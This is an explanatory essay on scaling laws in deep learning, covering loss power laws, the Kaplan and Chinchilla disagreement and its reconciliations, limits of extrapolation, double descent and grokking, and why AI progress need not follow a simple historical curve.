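# Scaling in Deep Learning, and Why AI Progress Need Not Follow a Simple Historical Curve

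## Scaling curves and the shapes people fit to them

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which researchers train large neural networks on examples instead of writing rules by hand. From about 2020, developers improved their language models largely by using larger networks, more training text and more computation. Large training runs are expensive, so developers first train a series of small models, plot how well each performs, fit a curve through the points and extend it to the planned size. The plot is called a scaling curve, and the fitted formula is called a scaling law. Other people plot performance against time and extend the curve to future years. Both methods require someone to choose a shape for the curve, and predictions beyond the last data point depend on that choice.

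### Training, loss and tasks

A neural network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model is a network that predicts text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then checks which token came next and adjusts the weights to give that token a slightly higher probability. This first stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. Inference is the use of the finished model. A reasoning model writes out long working during inference before it answers.

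The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that developers held back from training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2.3 to about 10%. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because nobody can be certain of every next word. Researchers use the term "irreducible loss" for the part that no amount of scale removes.

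Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at roughly six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

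Few users care about loss itself. They want a model to do arithmetic, write code or answer science questions. Researchers call tests of these abilities downstream tasks. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, so it has a ceiling of 100%. It often has a floor too, because random guessing scores 25% on average on a four-option test.

### What a logarithmic axis does

Scaling charts use logarithmic axes because compute ranges over many powers of ten. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent multiplication by the same factor, rather than addition of the same amount as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. The meaning of a straight line on a chart therefore depends on whether each axis is ordinary or logarithmic.

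Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that in the well-known compute plot of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute, even though the line runs smoothly from one corner to the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that a logarithmic vertical axis makes explosive growth look gradual, while a logarithmic horizontal axis makes diminishing returns look like steady progress. Test scores plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis often look straight between about 20% and 80%, but turn out to be the middle of an S-curve when the chart covers a wider range.

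In the experiment in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated exponential growth on a linear scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* compared about 2,000 people reading pandemic charts, and those shown logarithmic axes made predictions that were too high and, on average, unreasonable. The participants were members of the public looking at epidemics, so specialists may not make errors of the same size.

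### From a date to a test score

People often conflate three relations that together connect a calendar date to a score on a task. The first links the date to the amount of compute that developers can afford, the second links compute to loss, and the third links loss to score.

Loss falls in an orderly way as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues found that a single simple formula described this relationship over many powers of ten of compute, but they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

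The relationship between loss and score need not have the same shape. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) models it with an S-shaped curve because weak models with high loss guess at random, strong models with low loss cannot score above 100%, and the score must rise somewhere in between. Scores averaged over many tests change more gradually. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), the average error followed a simple exponential as loss fell, as one would expect if scores on different tasks rise at different losses. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the S-curve method also assumes that average loss contains everything needed to predict every task, and that the S has one particular formula. But two models with the same average loss can be good at different things, and the method would predict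 the same scores for both.

How fast training compute grows over time depends on money, chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. Without longer runs, the remaining growth is about 3.6-fold a year, and it has to come from using more or better chips in each run. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If those rates held, the largest runs would use a growing share of the world's new chips, which could continue for some years but not indefinitely.

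Progress over time is the product of the three. In the notation of calculus, with S for score, L for loss, C for compute and t for time:

dS/dt = (dS/dL) × (dL/d log C) × (d log C/dt)

AI progress depends on several factors, and it need not be smooth just because one of them is. Better methods and data also lower the loss reached with a given amount of compute, so the relationship between compute and loss changes from year to year.

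### Five shapes

| Shape | Formula | Where it plots as a straight line | What it predicts beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + b·t | Two ordinary axes | The same gain every year, without end |
| Power law | y = a·x^(−b) | Two logarithmic axes | Each doubling of x multiplies y by 2^(−b); y nears zero and never gets there |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(r·t) | Logarithmic vertical axis, ordinary time axis | A constant doubling time, no ceiling, a finite value at every date |
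| Sigmoid (S-curve) | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−m))) | Neither kind of axis | Fastest growth at date m, when y is half of K, then flattening towards K |
| Hyperbola | y = C/(s − t) | 1/y against time | Each doubling takes half of the time left; infinity at date s |

In the hyperbola's formula C is only a constant, not compute.

Each growth curve also implies a theory of what drives growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) compares three equations. In an exponential, the growth rate per unit of y is constant (dy/dt = r·y). In a sigmoid, it falls as y approaches the ceiling K, because of crowding or scarcity. In a hyperbola, it rises in proportion to y (dy/dt = y²/C).

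For a long time, a hyperbola was the best description of human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at keeping itself alive. They fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates spanning two millennia, with a typical error of about 7%, and it reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day in their title, Friday 13 November, was a joke based on von Foerster's birthday, as the biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that the formula matched the real numbers until the 1990s. She notes that on this curve the doubling time, about 30 years in 1960, would have shrunk to five years in 2016 and to half a year by late 2025.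 For 2023 the curve gives roughly 50 billion people, but the actual population was 8.06 billion.

The sigmoid, which assumes that growth must stop, also did badly for population. A sigmoid stays below the exponential it starts from, but Yakovenko's data show population running above its early exponential from about 3000 BCE and accelerating further around 1700. A forecaster in 1700 who predicted that population would soon level off would have been too low for three centuries.

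People who doubt that exponential growth will continue usually propose a sigmoid instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees that every exponential ends, but argues that this doesn't tell us when. The algebra supports this argument. Long before the midpoint m, a sigmoid with ceiling K and growth rate r is approximately K·e^(−r·m)·e^(r·t), which is an exponential. Early data can fix r and the product K·e^(−r·m), but not K or m separately, so any predicted date for the bend must rest on other evidence. For example, if the quantity doubles every year, a ceiling ten times as high with a midpoint 3.3 years later fits the early points equally well.

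### An invented example

Suppose that compute C grows fourfold a year and that loss L falls as C^(−0.05), an exponent close to the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Each year then multiplies the loss by 4^(−0.05), or about 0.933. Suppose also that the score on some task is 1/(1 + exp(20(L − 2.5))), an S-curve centred on a loss of 2.5. All values below are made up.

| Year | Compute (start = 1) | Loss | Task score |
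|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.80 | about 0.3% |
| 2 | 16 | 2.61 | about 10% |
| 3 | 64 | 2.44 | about 78% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.27 | about 99% |

The loss falls steadily, by about 7% a year. The task score barely changes at first, then gains 68 percentage points in a single year, then levels off near its maximum. The score is rising by about 0.02 points a year when the loss is 3.0, and at a rate of 87 points a year when the loss is 2.5, even though the loss is by then falling slightly more slowly in absolute terms.

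A straight line through years 0 and 1 gives a forecast of about 1% for year 4, while an exponential through years 1 and 2 gives more than 300% for year 3. The scores are not random, and someone who knew both formulas and could measure the tiny early scores exactly could have worked out the whole table from the first two rows. In practice, the early scores are too small to measure that precisely. A score of 0.005% in year 0 means one right answer in about 22,000 questions, which is indistinguishable from zero on an ordinary test.

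Yearly scores also depend on how much compute grows each year. With the same network and task, the score in year 3 would have been about 39% if compute had only doubled that year, and about 97% if it had grown tenfold.

Performance on real tasks can be more predictable than this. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) forecast accuracy directly from compute, without first forecasting the loss, because they argued that two-stage forecasts compound the errors of each stage. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute, which can itself produce an S-shaped curve. On twelve benchmarks, the formula predicted the scores of larger models excluded from the fit with an average error of about two percentage points;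 the worst error, on school mathematics problems, was nearly six. This is a good result, but the extrapolation was short. The largest model had 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit, equivalent to about fourteen months of growth at Epoch AI's fivefold annual rate, and the training recipe stayed the same throughout.

### Two claims to test

Training loss has been among the more predictable quantities in deep learning, so the claim that deep learning does not improve linearly or predictably is too broad and needs to be tested separately for each measure of progress. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, already noted both that loss had continued to follow the forecast curve and that the model could pick up new tasks from a few examples, an ability that the standard benchmarks had given little reason to expect.

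The other claim is that nobody should assume by default that AI progress will follow a standard historical curve, whether a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve. Someone could still justify any of these shapes with evidence for the process behind it.

Neither claim implies a slowdown. A forecaster can guess too low, as anyone who looked at year 1 of the invented example would have, and the links can speed up as well as stall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.

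## The power law for training loss and its corrections

The case for predictable progress is strongest for loss, and it predates today's language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grow in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of each dataset, roughly doubling the subset size each time. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best and plotted its error. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

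They described a curve with three regions. In the small-data region, a model can only guess; image classifiers stayed there until they had roughly 25 pictures of each kind of object. In the power-law region, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. In the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens because some outcomes are unpredictable and some examples are mislabeled. The team saw this plateau only in toy problems, not in any real application. The power law therefore describes only the middle region, and measurements from that region alone don't show where it ends.

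Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but most measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent was 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.066 for language models that predict whole words. Ten times as much data therefore halves a speech recogniser's error but cuts the language model's loss by only 14%. Better network designs reduced the error but did not increase the exponent. Two very different language model designs had almost exactly the same exponent, and the team found nothing that changed it.

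### Steady gains need multiplying inputs

Kaplan and colleagues applied the same approach to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors. They fitted a separate power law for each input, for cases where the other inputs were not limiting performance.

| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss when the input grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
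| Compute, divided in the best way between model size and data | 0.050 | 11% |

To keep reducing the loss by the same percentage, a developer must therefore multiply the inputs by the same factor each time. If the developer instead raises the compute budget by the same amount each year, from 1 unit to 2, then 3 and so on, the loss falls by 3.4% on the step from 1 to 2, but by only 0.5% on the step from 9 to 10.

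Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they showed that their formulas could not all hold indefinitely. They found that most of any increase in compute was best used to enlarge the model, with training text growing slowly. With enough compute, the compute formula therefore predicted a lower loss than the data formula allowed for that much text. The two curves crossed at around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the scale was uncertain by about a factor of ten. The team guessed that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

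Much of this contradiction came from the slow growth in data. If data grow as the square root of compute instead, the loss predicted by the data formula falls as compute to the power −0.048, almost as fast as the compute formula predicts. Another team recommended this rate of data growth two years later.

### Chinchilla reverses the advice on model size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They described the loss with one formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

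L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model means less text. The best division is the one at which the benefit of a 1% larger model exactly cancels the harm of 1% less text, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Solving for N and D gives:

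N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

When α and β are similar, both exponents are close to 0.5, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, while Kaplan and colleagues had 0.73. With ten times the compute, the optimal model under the older law is about 5.5 times as large and is trained on 1.8 times as much text. Under the newer law, model size and text should each increase by a factor of about 3.2.

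DeepMind already had a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher. The formula implied that Gopher was far too large for the compute used to train it, so the team used about the same amount to train a smaller model, Chinchilla. The loss rows below come from putting the two models' sizes into the formula, with exponents to four decimal places.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
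| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Extra loss from limited model size | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Limited data added about four times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size did. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the later forecast in March 2022, with no more training compute than Gopher. A forecaster who extended the existing trend in model size would have missed this, because the improvement came from abandoning that trend.

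The comparison is good evidence for the new advice, although it rests on only two large runs. The team also gave Chinchilla a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so the division of the budget may not explain the whole gain. Their law also showed signs of curving. Lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest runs had different slopes, which suggested that the best model for a very large budget might be even smaller than the law predicted.

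### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training programs usually raise it during a warm-up period and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so they took early measurements before the learning rate had dropped, which made short training look worse than it was.

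Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different main cause. The 2020 study had left embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in a model's vocabulary, out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model, but they make up half the total when a model has about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula, using the small model sizes and counting method of the 2020 study, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. A power law fitted the relation between compute and the best model size well over the range of the study, although the relation is not a power law when parameters are counted this way.

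Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 real training runs. They reproduced the older result and then corrected the method step by step. These are the exponents on one of their two datasets:

| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Method of Kaplan and colleagues, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
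| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The original warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, that was longer than the best length of training, so they needed extra text just to finish the warm-up. Matching the learning-rate schedule, the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had offered, made little difference.

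The two reconciliations differ on how much each cause contributed to the disagreement, but both trace it to choices that matter most in small models. Each line in the table, including the one with an exponent of 0.84, accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its data, so researchers could not have spotted the problem from the quality of the fit. Meanwhile, developers had trained several very large models on too little text.

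### The refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI corrected the Chinchilla formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered about 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their refit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

The original fitting program stopped before it found the best values because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text added an error of about 13% to the data term at typical dataset sizes. The reported uncertainty was far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

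The original values implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the 20 used for Chinchilla and the team's other two methods. The refit gives about 20, so the practical advice did not change. But the refit substantially lowers the estimate of how much loss remained to be removed, putting Chinchilla's calculated loss 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.23.

The predicted drop in total loss from extra compute is also smaller with a floor. With the refitted values, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. At Chinchilla's scale that is less than 3% of the total loss, compared with 11% under the 2020 formula, which had no floor. However, Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure than total loss, and that even a small reduction in that distance could greatly improve quality.

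Later checks have mostly supported the ratio of 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those a standard formula gives, but that fitting with either set gave a ratio of about 20. Deliberately multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across budgets, while adding the same number to every count, much as including or omitting embeddings does, made the best ratio drift as budgets grew. The fitting methods can also introduce bias. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines one of the three original methods, which fits a parabola to models trained on equal budgets, and identifies systematic errors when the true curve is lopsided or the tested sizes are off-centre.

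### How well small runs predict large ones

A developer needs the law to predict the loss of new training runs, and in several recent tests its predictions were accurate. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small runs and predicted the loss of five new models, trained with up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. The largest error was 0.66%. For language models, *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on mixtures of good and poor text that were not used in the fit. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%.

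Small errors in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 1% at Chinchilla's scale takes about twice the compute. Smaller models are further from the floor, so the same percentage reduction takes a smaller increase in compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of models up to 20 times as large, some of which were trained on the same text 64 times. The typical error was about 8%. That is respectable for such small experiments, but by the 2020 exponent an 8% difference in loss corresponds to almost five times the compute.

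How far a formula is extrapolated also affects its accuracy. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes the original Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for runs with 50 times the compute were noticeably worse, and they deteriorated further as the gap widened. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) extrapolated a shorter distance on the same data, from models with up to 4 billion parameters to larger ones, and two formulas had average errors of 1.3% and 0.8%. In another of the paper's tests, a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters.

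Li and Maddison replaced the Chinchilla formula with a simplified simulation of training, in which random noise disturbs each step. Their model also accounts for batch size, the amount of text processed between weight updates. It predicted losses for runs with up to 1,000 times the compute of those used to fit it. The largest run it was tested on used about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the method has not yet been shown to work at the scale where developers most need it.

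Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, asked why scaling laws fitted to small models were often unreliable. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. For each size they tried many random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations work well. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

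This fits with what Porian and colleagues found about badly tuned small models. It differs in emphasis from Pearce and Song, since Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable law whichever way they counted parameters. Hestness and colleagues had a similar problem in 2017 with their largest datasets, where points drifted above the line and better settings usually closed much of the gap. So a bend in a scaling curve can reflect a real limit or poor tuning, and a straight line is partly the result of careful tuning.

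Even well-tuned small models did not determine the curve far beyond the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. They also compared two ways of arranging the layers in a transformer, and the one called pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. The fitted curves implied that the other arrangement would eventually overtake pre-norm if each had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of a small error in the exponent grows with logarithmic distance from the data, and that uncertainty about the floor adds to it.

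### What a fitted law leaves open

A well-fitted law predicts loss for one training recipe and one kind of data, when extrapolated a moderate distance. Changing the data changes the constants. When *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the Chinchilla formula to a different collection of web text, the loss floor was 1.87 and both exponents were 0.35. The best balance between model size and training data can also depend on the recipe. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that, for a given amount of compute, they do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as the Chinchilla law prescribes, and a correspondingly smaller model.

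Developers change both the training recipe and the data between generations of models. Loss can therefore follow a smooth law for each recipe and still improve suddenly when someone finds a better recipe, as happened with Chinchilla, or disappoint when the available data get worse. The formula doesn't predict when the next such change will come or how large it will be.

The formula also doesn't predict how useful a model with a given loss will be. Chinchilla's calculated loss was only about 2% below Gopher's, but its MMLU score was nearly eight percentage points higher. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities, but only when they trained on the same data. Even then, researchers have to measure which abilities correspond to each loss, and Lourie and colleagues warn that this relationship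 can change with the experimental setup.

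## Test error that rises with size or falls late: double descent and grokking

Error that follows a power law with a floor can only fall. In some small experiments, however, error on new examples rises as the network grows, or stays high for most of training and then drops quickly. Each experiment uses one kind of network and one task, so the changes in training recipe and data between generations of language models can't explain these curves.

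### The classical U and the second descent

Training error is the share of its training examples that a model gets wrong, and test error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. Statistics textbooks predict that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. It falls at first because the model can capture more real patterns, then rises because the model also fits accidents of the training set, such as mislabelled pictures, which statisticians call overfitting. Practitioners nevertheless routinely trained large networks until they made no training errors and got accurate predictions on new examples, where the textbook account predicts poor ones.

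In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) put both observations on a single curve. They trained networks with one layer of hidden units on 4,000 handwritten digits. As the layer grew, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again, a pattern they called double descent. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, where the network was just large enough to fit every training example. An exact fit takes about one parameter per example for each possible answer, so 4,000 digits with ten possible answers need about 40,000 parameters. In a related type of model trained on 10,000 digits, the version at the peak had no predictive ability, while much larger versions beat the best small ones.

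At the peak, essentially one setting of the parameters fits all the training examples, and the fitted function must twist sharply to pass through them all, including the noisy ones. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and common training methods tend to find a smooth one. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting curves to ten points. The overall size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 adjustable terms to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became smoother. In a similar example from Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a polynomial of degree 1,000 passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve.

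This explanation is not specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows the same double descent in a linear model and traces the first descriptions of it to about three decades before Belkin and colleagues' work.

### When a larger network or more data makes things worse

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found double descent in image classifiers and in transformers that translate text. In their main experiment, they gave 15% of the training pictures a random wrong label and trained networks of increasing width for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The wrong labels made the peak in test error higher. With correct labels, test error only plateaued for networks that sorted pictures into ten classes, but it still peaked for networks that sorted them into 100 classes and for translation models.

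To locate the peak, the team defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. Test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can pass this point during a single run, with its test error falling, rising and then falling again. The rule is still informal because the team had no principled way to choose how small "almost zero" must be or to say how wide the affected range around the peak is.

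More training data also moves the peak towards larger models, so a network that was past the peak can end up at it. In German-to-English translation, 18,000 training samples generally gave a lower test loss than 4,000, but some sizes of transformer had a higher loss with the larger set. Hestness and colleagues saw no such reversal when they increased their data, but they had picked the best model size for each dataset, which avoids the peak.

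Regularisation can steer around it too. This is any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, most simply by penalising large weights. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied it first in linear regression, where the task is to find coefficients β that minimise

‖Xβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Here X is the inputs, y is the answers, and λ is the strength of the penalty. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best λ is dσ²/‖β\*‖², where d is the number of coefficients, σ² is the variance of the noise, and β\* is the true coefficients. The team proved that with this penalty, extra data never raises the expected test error, and proved a similar result for larger models. In their example with 500 coefficients, setting λ = 125 removes the peak from the curve, so that it only falls.

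The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but image classifiers behaved similarly. Their test error fell almost steadily with size when the penalty was tuned separately for each size. No single penalty was best for every size, so a developer who tunes one model and reuses its settings can still see test error peak. The theory also has exceptions. In a constructed example with very uneven noise, going from one training example to two raised the expected error from below 8.157 to above 8.179, even with the best penalty for each.

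Early stopping, which ends training when test error stops improving, has a similar effect. In the 2019 experiments it removed most of the peaks, though one remained in an image classifier trained on correct labels. The team saw no case in which more data hurt performance when training stopped at the best point. Much of double descent therefore depends on training choices, as did the scaling-law slopes that Porian and colleagues corrected.

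### Grokking: a million steps to learn division

In grokking, test error falls unexpectedly late in training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to zero at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Their best-known run used division with a limit of 97, and the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about the numbers' size or order.

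| Optimisation steps | Accuracy on training equations | Accuracy on unseen equations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Nearly perfect | About chance |
| 100,000 | Nearly perfect | First signs of improvement |
| Close to 1,000,000 | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

The loss on unseen equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. At step 50,000, a forecaster would have had 49,000 steps of evidence that the network had memorised its examples and would learn nothing more. That forecast would have held up to step 100,000 for the formula x³ + xy² + y, on which the network didn't generalise even with 95% of the equations to train on. A flat curve at step 50,000 therefore doesn't show whether a jump will follow.

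The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the number of steps by about five to eight. With larger training sets, accuracy on unseen equations lagged less behind accuracy on seen ones. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments.

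Grokking can also occur outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They traced the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights.

### Gradual change beneath the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network before its test accuracy jumps. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but test accuracy rose only after about 10,000 epochs.

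The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, it computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them with a standard identity:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. It does this for five values of k, each giving a wave of a different frequency, and the five waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer. The team tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. The loss rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except the five.

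They used this to build two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the network's behaviour changes. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures performance on the training pairs, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Phase | Change inside the network | Test loss |
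|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Excluded loss falls: the network fits its training pairs without the five frequencies | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises: rotation gradually replaces memory | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Drops suddenly |

The network had learned the general method well before the jump in test accuracy, and test loss dropped suddenly when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other regularisation. Weight decay can't be the full explanation, though, because the division run that took a million steps used none. With enough training data the delay disappeared, although training and test loss both still dropped sharply after some number of epochs.

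These measures explain the jump only in hindsight. The team needed the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that researchers still typically derive progress measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of its training. It describes grokking as the setting where this approach has worked most completely.

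### A formula with bends

The usual scaling formulas can't describe an error that rises and falls again. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a more flexible one from astrophysics:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Here y is the error or another measure of performance, and x is whatever grows, such as model size, data, compute or training steps. ∏ means that the brackets for all n bends are multiplied together. Once the floor a is subtracted, the curve on two logarithmic axes is a chain of n + 1 nearly straight segments.

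| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The limit that y approaches as x grows |
| b | The height of the first segment |
| c₀ | The steepness of the first segment |
| cᵢ | The change in steepness at bend i |
| dᵢ | The value of x at which bend i occurs |
| fᵢ | The width of bend i; a small value makes it sharp |

Far below the first bend, that bend's bracket is close to 1, and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above the bend, the bracket behaves like (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. If that sum is negative, the error rises with scale until another bend turns it down again. The formula therefore needs two bends and nine fitted constants to describe double descent.

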